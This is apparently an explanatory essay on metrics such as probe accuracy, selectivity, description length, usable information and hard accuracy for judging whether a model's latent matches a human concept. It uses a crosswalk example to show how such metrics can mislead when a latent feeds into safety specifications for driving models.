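# Metrics for how well a latent variable matches a human concept

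## Latents, human concepts and the claim a safety specification needs

A latent variable, or latent, is a number (or a list of numbers) that a learned model computes internally from its inputs. A driving model might reduce each camera frame to a few hundred latents and use only those to decide when to brake. Training shapes the latents to help the model do its job, without engineers assigning them meanings. People interpret them afterwards. For example, they might find a latent that rises when someone steps into the road and name it "person in the path".

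People use metrics for how well a latent matches a human concept to justify naming the latent after that concept. Some metrics measure how accurately a simple classifier can recover the concept from the latent. Others measure how changing the latent affects the model's behaviour. They don't all measure the same thing, and a latent can score very well on several of them while tracking something other than what its name suggests. Such a mismatch may be a minor problem in a research paper, but it matters much more once somebody writes the named latent into a safety requirement and proves theorems about it.

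### World models, encoders and latents

A world model is a learned model that encodes observations into an internal state and predicts how that state changes with actions. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe its parts in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The encoder turns an observation o into a latent, z = E(o), and the latent dynamics predict the next latent from the current one and an action a, z′ ~ f(z, a). For safety, they add a classifier on the latent that outputs a negative value when the situation is unsafe. A robot can then compare plans by running f forward, without moving. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained such a model for a simulated car. Its encoder maps a 128-by-128-pixel image and the car's heading to a latent of 544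 numbers.

Behind the observation is the world itself, and it helps to give it a symbol of its own. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, write x for the true state of the world, g for the sensors and y = g(x) for the observation. The latent is then a function of the state:

Φ(x) = E(g(x))

Information can be lost when the camera records the scene or when the encoder turns the image into a latent. A person hidden behind a parked van doesn't appear in the pixels, so no encoder can recover them. The encoder can also drop information that the camera did record. Mootz and colleagues recount that a common training objective, predicting the next latent, can be minimized by an encoder that keeps only features irrelevant to control. If two states share a latent, any rule that uses only the latent must treat them the same way,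 even if the difference matters to a pedestrian.

### Concepts, nuisance features and shift

Here, a human concept is a property people can judge in a situation, written as a function c that gives each world state x a label c(x). For "person in the path", c(x) is 1 if there is a person in the path and 0 otherwise. The function takes the world state rather than the image because the person behind the van is there even if the image doesn't show them. Writing the concept as a function also requires decisions that everyday language leaves open, such as whether a child with one foot off the kerb is in the path, or whether a cyclist counts. Somebody has to settle such cases before any score means much, since every score compares the latent with these labels.

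A readout is any fixed function r from the latent to a concept label. It can be a small trained classifier, called a probe, or a threshold on one latent. Whether the latent matches the concept then depends on how r(Φ(x)) compares with c(x), and for which inputs x.

A latent can appear to match a concept while responding to a nuisance feature, which is a property that occurs with the concept in the training data but is not the concept. For example, people cross roads mostly at crosswalks, so painted stripes and people often appear together in driving footage. A latent that responds to stripes will look much like one that responds to people until the car reaches a road with no stripes. Distribution shift is the difference between the data used for training or testing and the data met in use. An environment is a named condition under which people collect data, such as a city, a season or a source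 dataset.

### Why a specification depends on the link

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees instead of relying on extensive testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes, in the vocabulary of that world model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world models include both hand-written equations and learned networks, but the difficulty with latents arises only in the learned ones.

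The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme along these lines, called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59m in funding, and its researchers are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA (2025) said the programme changed course because frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected.

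A latent would enter such a proof through the specification, because nobody knows how to define a person in terms of pixels, so the concept has to be learned. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0 (no specification) to Level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want). At Level 4, the top of the specification is ordinary logic, while neural components supply "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states", which are latents labeled with human concepts.

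Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, had already worked out what this looks like in practice. They wanted to prove that a driving network f slows down at stop signs, and since nobody can write out every possible stop sign in logic, they used a second network g, trained to spot them. The property becomes:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

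A verifier translates the networks and the property into one logical formula, and a solver searches for a camera image x that violates the property. If the solver shows there is none, the property holds for every input, including images nobody ever collected. This is a much stronger guarantee than a test set gives, but it relies on g to identify stop signs. If g detects red octagons but misses a stop sign half covered in snow, the theorem remains true even though the car drives through. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f so that the two do not share systematic errors. This is sensible, but it does not help if both datasets contain the same nuisance feature.

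The same substitution happens inside world models. The safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues steers a robot away from a failure set, which they define as the latents to which a trained classifier gives a negative value. They acknowledge that even if the filter were computed perfectly, its assurance would extend no further than the training data behind the world model and the classifier.

Better world models mostly move this problem elsewhere. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes world models written as programs, whose transitions a verifier can show to be exact. The dynamics then add no error, and any remaining error is in the specification and in perception, which link the symbols to the world.

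A more promising approach is to avoid the concept. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes formalise safety for a whole vehicle when they cannot formalise what a correct object detector is. A rule such as "keep a minimum distance from anything solid" does not refer to people. This approach reduces the problem and, where it works, is probably the better specification. But some internal variable still has to track the concept "solid object within ten metres", and a car that brakes as hard for a plastic bag as for a child will cause other accidents.

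A variable can have the wrong name without anyone noticing until it is used in a new rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car trained under the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Training rewards only the right stop-or-go decision, and the rule treats the two concepts symmetrically, so the model can activate its "red_light" variable for pedestrians as well and still get every decision right. Suppose an emergency rule is then added that lets the car proceed if no pedestrian is on the road. When the car meets a pedestrian, the model labels them "red_light", detects no pedestrian, and the car goes. The images need not have changed for this error to appear.

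### The crosswalk example

A small invented example will serve for computing scores throughout. A driving model looks at camera frames. The concept c is "person in the path", and the nuisance feature n is "crosswalk marking in view". Each is present in half of the training frames, and they agree in 95% of them:

| Share of training frames | Marking in view (n = 1) | No marking in view (n = 0) |
|---|---|---|
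| Person in path (c = 1) | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| No person in path (c = 0) | 2.5% | 47.5% |

The encoder produces a latent z1, which equals n exactly, and a latent z2, which is random noise independent of both the people and the paint. The model brakes when z1 = 1 and otherwise drives on. An engineer who watches z1 on training footage sees it switch on with people 19 times out of 20 and names it "person in the path".

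The example unrealistically puts a person in front of the car half of the time to keep the arithmetic easy, but the confusion it describes is plausible. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the software's outputs. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The board explained that she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Each switch discarded her tracking history, and the system recognised the emergency only 1.2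 seconds before impact.

The software's category "pedestrian" failed to match pedestrians on the road in the same way as in the example, although here the mismatch came from a design choice rather than a latent that tracked paint. The board identified the operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause. Uber's test cars had by then driven that route about 50,000 times.

### Entropy and mutual information

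Several of the scores use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty itself is entropy. For a variable with possible values v, each with probability p(v), the entropy in bits is

H = − Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does c in the example, since a person is in the path in half of the frames. A variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(c | z), is the uncertainty about c that remains, on average, once z is known. Mutual information is the difference:

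I(c; z) = H(c) − H(c | z)

Whichever value z1 takes, it disagrees with c with probability 0.05, so the remaining uncertainty about c is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. That leaves I(c; z1) ≈ 0.71 bits out of the 1 bit in c. The noise z2 carries 0 bits about c. z1 also carries the full 1 bit about n, but only someone who has thought of crosswalks will compute that number.

Mutual information depends on the data as well as on the latent. Suppose the car moves to a town where people cross anywhere, so that markings and people agree in only half of the frames, with each still present half of the time. I(c; z1) drops from 0.71 to 0, although the encoder has not changed. If they agree in only 5% of frames, mutual information goes back up to 0.71, because a variable that is almost always wrong is as informative as one that is almost always right if it is flipped, which the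 car does not do.

Kim and colleagues use the same formula but replace c with a safe-or-unsafe label. They estimate a lower bound on the formula's value with a trained probe and find that plain accuracy can overstate how much a camera reveals about safety.

### Four claims about a readout

Saying that a latent "represents" people in the path can mean claims of very different strength. Let err_Q(r) be the error of the readout r under a distribution Q, meaning the probability that r(Φ(x)) ≠ c(x) when x is drawn from Q. In the crosswalk example, the obvious readout is z1 itself, and its error is the share of frames that contain markings or people but not both, which is 5% in training.

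The average claim is that the readout is rarely wrong on data like the test data. With P for the distribution behind the test data and ε for the tolerated error,

err_P(r) ≤ ε

This claim is about random draws from one distribution, and it holds for z1 with ε = 0.05. Most guarantees from testing have this form. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without an intervention, from which we may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles in the same operating domain. If human drivers later get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the conclusion may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed.

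The tested-shift claim covers a list of environments e₁, …, e_k, each with its own distribution P_e:

err_{P_e}(r) ≤ ε for every e in {e₁, …, e_k}

This requirement is stricter, because a good result in Phoenix can no longer make up for a bad one in Oslo. But it still covers only a finite, hand-written list of cities. If every city on the list paints its crosswalks and most people use them, z1 passes in every city.

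For the bounded-shift claim, one states a whole set 𝒬 of distributions, usually infinite, and bounds the largest error anywhere in it:

max over Q in 𝒬 of err_Q(r) ≤ ε

Whether the claim holds for z1 depends on which distributions 𝒬 contains. If 𝒬 is the set of all distributions in which markings and people agree in at least 80% of frames, the claim holds with ε = 0.2. Without that restriction, the largest error is 100%. The statement "the latent is robust to shift" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which shifts.

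The pointwise claim has no probabilities in it. For a stated domain D of world states,

r(Φ(x)) = c(x) for every x in D

One counterexample refutes the pointwise claim, and the training data already contain many, because z1 is wrong about people in 5% of frames. If the claim holds on D, the error is zero under every distribution over D. Conversely, suppose 𝒬 includes, for each state in D, the distribution that puts all its weight on that state. With a deterministic encoder, the error on a single state is either 0 or 1, so a bounded-shift claim with any ε below 1 is equivalent to the pointwise claim.

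Safety specifications call for the bounded-shift and pointwise claims, and the reason is easiest to see by splitting up the bad event. If the car fails to brake for a person, then either the latent was on and the car didn't brake, or there was a person and the latent was off. So under any distribution Q,

Q(person, no braking) ≤ Q(latent on, no braking) + Q(person, latent off)

A verifier can drive the first term on the right to zero. In the crosswalk example it is already zero, since the model always brakes when z1 = 1. The other term is the share of frames in which the readout misses a person, and the proof about braking does not reduce it. In training, this term is 2.5% of frames. On a road without markings, it equals the entire share of frames with a person in the path, so the theorem gives these people no protection even though it still holds.

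The guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind are mainly a proof that covers all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The proof is about people only if the latent is on for every state in the proof's domain that has a person in the path. This requires the pointwise claim, or at least the half of it about misses. The probability bound requires a limit on misses under the distribution the car will meet. Nobody knows that distribution beforehand, so the limit has to hold for every distribution in a set that contains it.

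Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that the distribution will change, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner searches for actions that score well according to the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that this kind of optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If a route planner is told to avoid frames in which "person in the path" is on, and z1 is the latent used for that concept, the planner will learn to prefer streets without crosswalks, which are where z1 fails to detect people.

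The tolerated error rate also has to be far lower than one that looks good on a test set. Dalrymple and colleagues give a calculation for a faulty world model that also applies to a faulty readout. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a verified policy keeps to its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.05, this lower bound is about 0.6% over 100 steps. For the bound to be 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be around one in 100,000.

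Even a small error rate can mislead if it combines misses and false alarms. On a road with no markings, where people are in the path in 2% of frames, the latent z1 is always off. Its error is 2%, better than the 5% in training, yet it misses every person. A specification about people should therefore bound the miss rate, Q(latent off | person), which rises from 5% in training to 100% on that road.

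There are fair objections to requiring the pointwise claim. No encoder can satisfy it if D includes people whom the camera can't capture, so either D has to exclude such states or the concept has to become "visible person in the path". Xie and colleagues complain that when a verifier covers all possible inputs, its counterexamples often lie far from any real data and have little value. They would rather verify over realistic inputs, but they admit that these are very hard to describe mathematically. Another option is to settle for the average claim and add a monitor that switches to a backup when conditions leave the tested range, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves suggest for automated driving. This seems right as engineering, but the monitor then has to recognise "conditions outside the tested range". That is another concept read from sensors and latents, and the errors in reading it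 also need a bound.

### Whether the model's decisions use the latent

All four claims concern what one can read from a latent, and none establishes whether the model's decisions depend on it. The crosswalk example stipulates that the braking rule uses z1 and ignores z2, but in a trained network nobody knows beforehand which latents the decisions depend on. If the encoder also produced a latent equal to c in every state and the braking rule ignored it, the pointwise claim would hold for that latent, but the car would still hit anyone who crosses away from the paint. The "red_light" variable of Marconato and colleagues has the opposite defect, since the decisions do depend on it but its name is wrong.

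How much this matters depends on what uses the latent. The safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues sits outside the policy and overrides it whenever the latent looks unsafe, so the filter needs an accurate readout but does not need the policy to use the latent. By contrast, the argument "the model has a latent for people, so it will stop for them" requires both an accurate readout and a braking decision that depends on the latent. A high score for reading the concept shows only that the readout is accurate. Testing whether braking depends on the latent requires changing the latent, keeping everything else fixed and checking whether the car still brakes.

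## Probe accuracy

The most direct way to test whether a latent matches a concept is to train a probe to predict the concept's label from the latent, then measure how often the prediction is right. Many claims that a model "represents" something rest on this accuracy alone, and researchers usually trust it more than they should.

### Training and scoring a probe

Probing starts with a model whose training has finished. Researchers run the model on a set of inputs and store the latent z for each one. People, or an existing dataset, supply the label c(x). Part of this labelled set goes into fitting a linear classifier, which predicts that the concept is present when

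w · z + b > 0

Here w contains one weight per latent and b is an offset. Logistic regression, a common choice, turns w · z + b into a probability and chooses the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. The researchers then run the fitted probe on inputs they held back and measure how often it is right. The probe is a readout r, and its held-out accuracy estimates 1 − err_P(r), which supports the average claim but no stronger one.

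The weights also define a direction in the space of latents, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues named a concept activation vector (CAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To get one for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate the activations for pictures of striped things from those for random pictures, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. They warn that even a random set of pictures yields such a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only vectors whose relation to the model's output is consistent. This removes meaningless vectors but not ones that consistently represent a different concept. When they used a vector for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. They count this as a sign that the vector reflects its concept, since CEOs wear pinstripes, but a vector for business suits would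 presumably have given the same ranking.

In the crosswalk example, the probe gets z1, a latent that equals "marking in view", and z2, a latent that is noise. With enough data, logistic regression converges to a weight of about 5.9 for z1, a weight of about 0 for z2 and an offset of about −2.9. The probe then gives a 95% probability of a person when the marking is in view and 5% when it isn't. Its held-out accuracy is 95%, because the held-out frames come from the same roads as the training frames.

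But z1 never responds to people. The 95% is the share of frames in which people and markings are either both present or both absent. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of that share.

### What a high or low score can mean

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on the score one could get without the latent. For example, if the concept is whether a person is in the path, and people rarely are, always answering "no person" already scores close to 100%.

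Researchers often compare a probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Probes on these random networks are surprisingly accurate. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to recover parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from ELMo, a language model. Accuracy was 97.8% on a trained layer and 95.7% when the weights above the word embeddings were random.

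Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that a wide random network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth target. In their simulation, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for a linear probe to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly. The gap between trained and random networks is wider for DINOv3, a vision model used in practice. On synthetic scenes, a probe on the pretrained model explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals. With random weights, the probe explained 33%, or 66% after it was tuned on the random network.

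So a high score may mean that the latent holds the concept in a convenient form. It may also mean that the latent only preserves the input and the probe learned to compute the concept from it, or that the latent holds a correlate of the concept, as z1 does, and the probe uses that correlate.

A low score is also ambiguous. The property may be absent from the representation, which is how older studies cited by Belinkov interpreted low scores, or it may be there in a form that a linear probe can't recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. Suppose an encoder produces two latents, each 0 or 1 with equal frequency, that agree when the path is clear and differ when there is a person in it. Together they determine the concept exactly. Neither predicts the concept on its own, so logistic regression gives both a weight of 0 and does no better than chance.

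A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, would handle this pair easily, but it can also compute more of the concept itself, which makes a high score harder to interpret. Most corrections to probe accuracy are meant to address this trade-off.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a task that has nothing to do with the concept. In their main experiment the real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, so the probe can only do well by recognising words and memorising their labels. They then define

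selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural-network probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

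Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Part-of-speech probes are more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer has higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble natural language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. The same difficulty arises for driving footage, where no two frames are identical. One option would be to flip a coin for each street and give all its frames the same label, in which case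 a probe that did well would be recognising streets.

The crosswalk latent passes this test easily. Whether stripes are in view is of very little help in predicting which street the car is on, so the control accuracy stays near 50% and selectivity is about 45 points. High selectivity shows that the probe isn't just memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, draws the much stronger conclusion that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property", which is false for z1.

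A control can detect when a probe relies on a correlate of the concept, if it is designed around that correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching (copying a hidden state into another run of a language model) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the study's main layers beat this control.

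In the crosswalk example, this means shuffling the person labels separately within the frames with markings and the frames without. After shuffling, 95% of the marked frames still have the label "person", so the control probe also scores 95% and selectivity drops to 0. This shows that z1's accuracy comes from the markings, but the test was possible only because somebody thought of crosswalks beforehand.

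*Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether language models have seen benchmark questions in training, requires a random-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. In the driving example, that classifier might see the scene with the people masked out. If it predicts whether people are present about as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is little evidence that it detects a representation of people.

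### Description length

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with the number of bits it takes to communicate the labels. In their setup, Alice has the latents and the labels, while Bob has only the latents. Alice could send each label separately, which takes log₂ K bits per label if the K possible labels are equally likely. If the latents predict the labels, she can use a probe to compress the labels. But Bob needs the probe too, so the bits used to convey it count towards the total.

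In the version that is easier to run, the online code, Alice sends the labels in growing blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | latents in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the relation between latents and labels is simple, the probe picks it up early and the later blocks are cheap. In the other version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly:

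L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ p_θ(cᵢ | zᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over weights that the two agreed on beforehand, β is Alice's distribution after training, and E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the description length of the probe, and the second is the description length of the labels given the probe.

Description length corrects a failure of accuracy that selectivity only reveals. On ELMo's word embeddings, the neural-network probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative. With the variational code, the real labels took 163 kilobits and the random ones 267, because the probe needed many more weights to memorise the random labels. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while description length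 ranked them correctly in all ten.

The crosswalk latent, z1, also does well on description length. Sending 10,000 person labels uncompressed takes 10,000 bits. With z1 it takes about 2,860 bits, plus a little for the very simple rule "person if z1 is on". Description length can even favour z1 over latents that encode people perfectly. If those latents were so tangled that conveying the probe took 4,000 bits, their total would be longer than z1's.

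### Usable information

Mutual information can be high even when the encoding is tangled, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, argue that this assumption is often wrong. An intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it.

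They therefore restrict the observer to a family V of allowed predictors, for example all logistic regressions. The remaining uncertainty about the concept is then the best average score that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(c | z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](c)

where f[z](c) is the probability that f gives to the correct label after seeing z. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction from seeing the latent:

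I_V(z → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | z)

with H_V(c) computed in the same way but without the latent. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, it becomes the familiar R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of the target.

This definition makes the choice of probe family part of the reported result, so there is no need to agree on a single right probe. A low value means that the chosen family can't extract the concept, though another might. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate V-information reliably from samples when the family is not too complex, with an error that typically shrinks as 1/√N for N samples. By contrast, mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional latents.

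With logistic regression as V, z1 has 0.71 bits of usable information about people, the same as its mutual information. The pair of latents that agree when the path is clear has 0 bits of usable information, although its mutual information is the full 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap for nonlinear encodings in general. The metric therefore ranks z1, a paint detector, above the pair, which encodes people perfectly. This ranking is reasonable for judging what a linear layer could extract from the latents, but it would be a bad guide to which of them keeps tracking people on a new road.

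As with control tasks, probe accuracy can be adjusted for known correlates. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes giving the probe a baseline as an extra input and measuring how much information the latent adds. With "marking in view" as the baseline, z1 adds 0 bits. This again requires labels for the markings.

### Why the corrections miss a shared correlate

Suppose the footage were a little more extreme, so that people appeared in exactly the frames that have markings. A latent for people and a latent for markings would take the same value in every training and test frame. Both would get the same scores for accuracy, selectivity, description length and usable information, because these metrics are all computed from the latents and labels in those frames. Adding labels for the markings wouldn't help. Distinguishing the two latents would require frames that show people without markings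 or markings without people.

With 95% agreement, the scores differ a little. A perfect latent for people would reach 100% accuracy and 1 bit, while z1 reaches 95% and 0.71 bits. But no real latent is perfect, and a latent that tracks people but misses some of them in the dark could equally score 95%.

A probe can rely partly on other features even when the latents contain the real concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even in very favourable conditions. They assume that the latents separate into features caused by the concept and other features, and that the concept features alone allow 100% accuracy. Their probe maximises the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. If the other features also predict the label correctly for the examples nearest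 to the boundary, the probe will give those features some weight, because this widens the margin.

For example, suppose one latent, p, is positive when there is a person and negative when there isn't, with size 3 in clear frames and size 1 in murky ones. Another, m, is +1 with markings and −1 without. In the murky training frames, markings happen to appear exactly when people do, but some clear frames have only one of the two. A probe that uses only p classifies every training frame correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights p and m equally does so with a margin of about 1.41, so training selects it. After training, a person in a murky frame without markings gives p = 1 and m = −1. The first probe detects the person, but the second gives a score of exactly 0, on the boundary. If p is any weaker, the second probe misses the person, even though p alone is enough to detect them.

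Kutluozen and colleagues propose a check called reverse predictivity, which predicts the latents from the concept and measures how much of their variance the concept explains. For DINOv3's summary features, the concept explained 18% of the variance with pretrained weights and 2% with random weights. This comparison helps to rule out the possibility that the concept can be read out only because the network is rich. It does not rule out a latent that tracks only a correlate of the concept, since in the crosswalk example the concept explains 81% of the variance of z1.

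### Probes that have never seen the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much ordinary probes rely on correlates, using ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They trained probes on latents from a late layer to detect 148 object concepts, such as building, dog and car. The concepts came from Broden, a dataset with outlines of the objects in each image. Each probe had 50 training images with its concept and 50 without, and they tested it on 100 of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

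In one experiment, researchers trained a standard probe for a concept such as horses. They then ran it on other images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They trained a second probe with these 50 images as positive examples and ordinary horse-free images as negatives, so its training data contained no horses.

Averaged over the 148 concepts, the standard probes reached 81% accuracy on held-out images and the probes trained on mistakes reached 74%. Their directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By comparison, the standard probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Visualisations suggested that the car probe responded to roads and vegetation as well as to cars, and that the building probe often relied on the upper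 corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

The concept may account for more than 7 of the 81 points, because the standard probe selected the images for the second one, which builds in some similarity between the two directions. Many of the false positives for "dog" also appear to share the features of living animals, which are arguably part of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found evidence that the probes capture something real. Moving the latents in the "dog" direction raised ResNet50's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, where an irrelevant direction would give about 50%. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can reach 74% without any true examples of its concept, so a score in that range is poor evidence that a probe has found the concept.

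### Hard accuracy, segmentation score and augmentation robustness

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three further measurements. One of them, hard accuracy, is the probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that lack the concept. This is a simplified form of worst-group accuracy, which scores a classifier on the subgroup where it does worst. In a separate set of runs, with five repeats, the standard probes' accuracy fell from 0.829 on normal images to 0.551 on the altered ones, barely above chance.

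Replacing the backgrounds would show that z1, the crosswalk latent, relies on the background. After the swap, crosswalk markings are equally common in frames with and without people, so the accuracy of z1 drops to 50% whatever share of the new backgrounds has stripes. However, an object pasted onto a random scene looks odd and may disturb the encoder, so the editing itself could cause some of the drop.

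The segmentation score measures where in the image the probe's evidence comes from. ResNet50's latents form a grid, so one can split the probe's output w · z + b into a contribution from each grid position. Let φ⁺ be the map of positive contributions, with negative ones set to 0, and let m be the object's outline as a mask of ones and zeros. The score is

S = average over images of (sum of φ⁺ inside m) / (sum of φ⁺ everywhere)

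The standard probes scored 0.161, so on average about 84% of the positive evidence lay outside the object. The score may make the probes look worse than they are, because small objects pull it down (some cover only 1% of the image) and each position in a late layer also takes in information from a wide area around it.

Augmentation robustness measures how far the latents move along the probe's direction when an edit leaves the concept unchanged. The edits are flipping the image, removing colour, adding noise and replacing the background. With Δz for the change in the latents and w scaled to length 1,

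R = 1 − average over images of |w · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

A score of 1 means that the edit caused no change along the concept direction. This is the easiest of the three measurements to misread, because even a random direction would score about 0.997 in a space of about 100,000 dimensions, roughly the size of this layer. The standard probes scored lower, between 0.938 and 0.989. Their lowest score was for replaced backgrounds, the same kind of edit that reduced accuracy to near chance.

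The study also tested ways to train better probes. A segmentation-trained probe learns to make its map of contributions match the object's outline, while a standard probe learns only whether the object is in the image. A mixed probe averages the directions of these two probes. "Pooled" versions use the same weights at every position in the grid.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
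|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Segmentation-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 |
| Standard, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Segmentation-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |

Segmentation training lowers normal accuracy by almost 20 points and raises hard accuracy by 4. Choosing a probe by normal accuracy would therefore mean rejecting the one that holds up best when the background changes. Pooling improves both accuracies, and the pooled mixed probe seems the best compromise. But the highest hard accuracy is only 0.607, far too low for a safety requirement about people in the road.

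Standard and segmentation-trained probes became more accurate with more training examples, up to 250, since each counterexample can shift the boundary. Probes that take the difference between the average latents with and without the concept did not improve, because one horse on a beach hardly changes an average over 100 horses when the other 99 are on grass. Probes on later layers tend to be more accurate, but in several of those layers the "dog" direction had no special effect on dog breeds.

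Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. It covers only linear probes and objects that someone can outline, so it doesn't apply to a concept such as "the car ahead is about to brake". Segmentation-trained probes need outlines for training and tend to rely on textures, such as shiny metal for cars. None of the probes fully matched its concept, and perhaps no linear probe could when the layer doesn't encode the concept linearly. An augmentation also stops being an informative test once someone has used it in training. Hard accuracy, as they define it, tests only for reliance on the background. A latent that responds to shoes or an upright posture would keep its score when the street behind the person changes, but could still miss someone in a wheelchair.

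## Scores for matching one unit to one concept

Many interpretability studies don't train a probe. Instead, they compare a single unit's activations with concept labels and name the unit after the concept that fits best. The unit can be a neuron, a direction in latent space, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This method avoids the risk that a trained probe might compute the concept itself. But the choice of score matters a lot, because several popular scores give almost the same value whether the name is good or bad.

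### Comparing activations with labels

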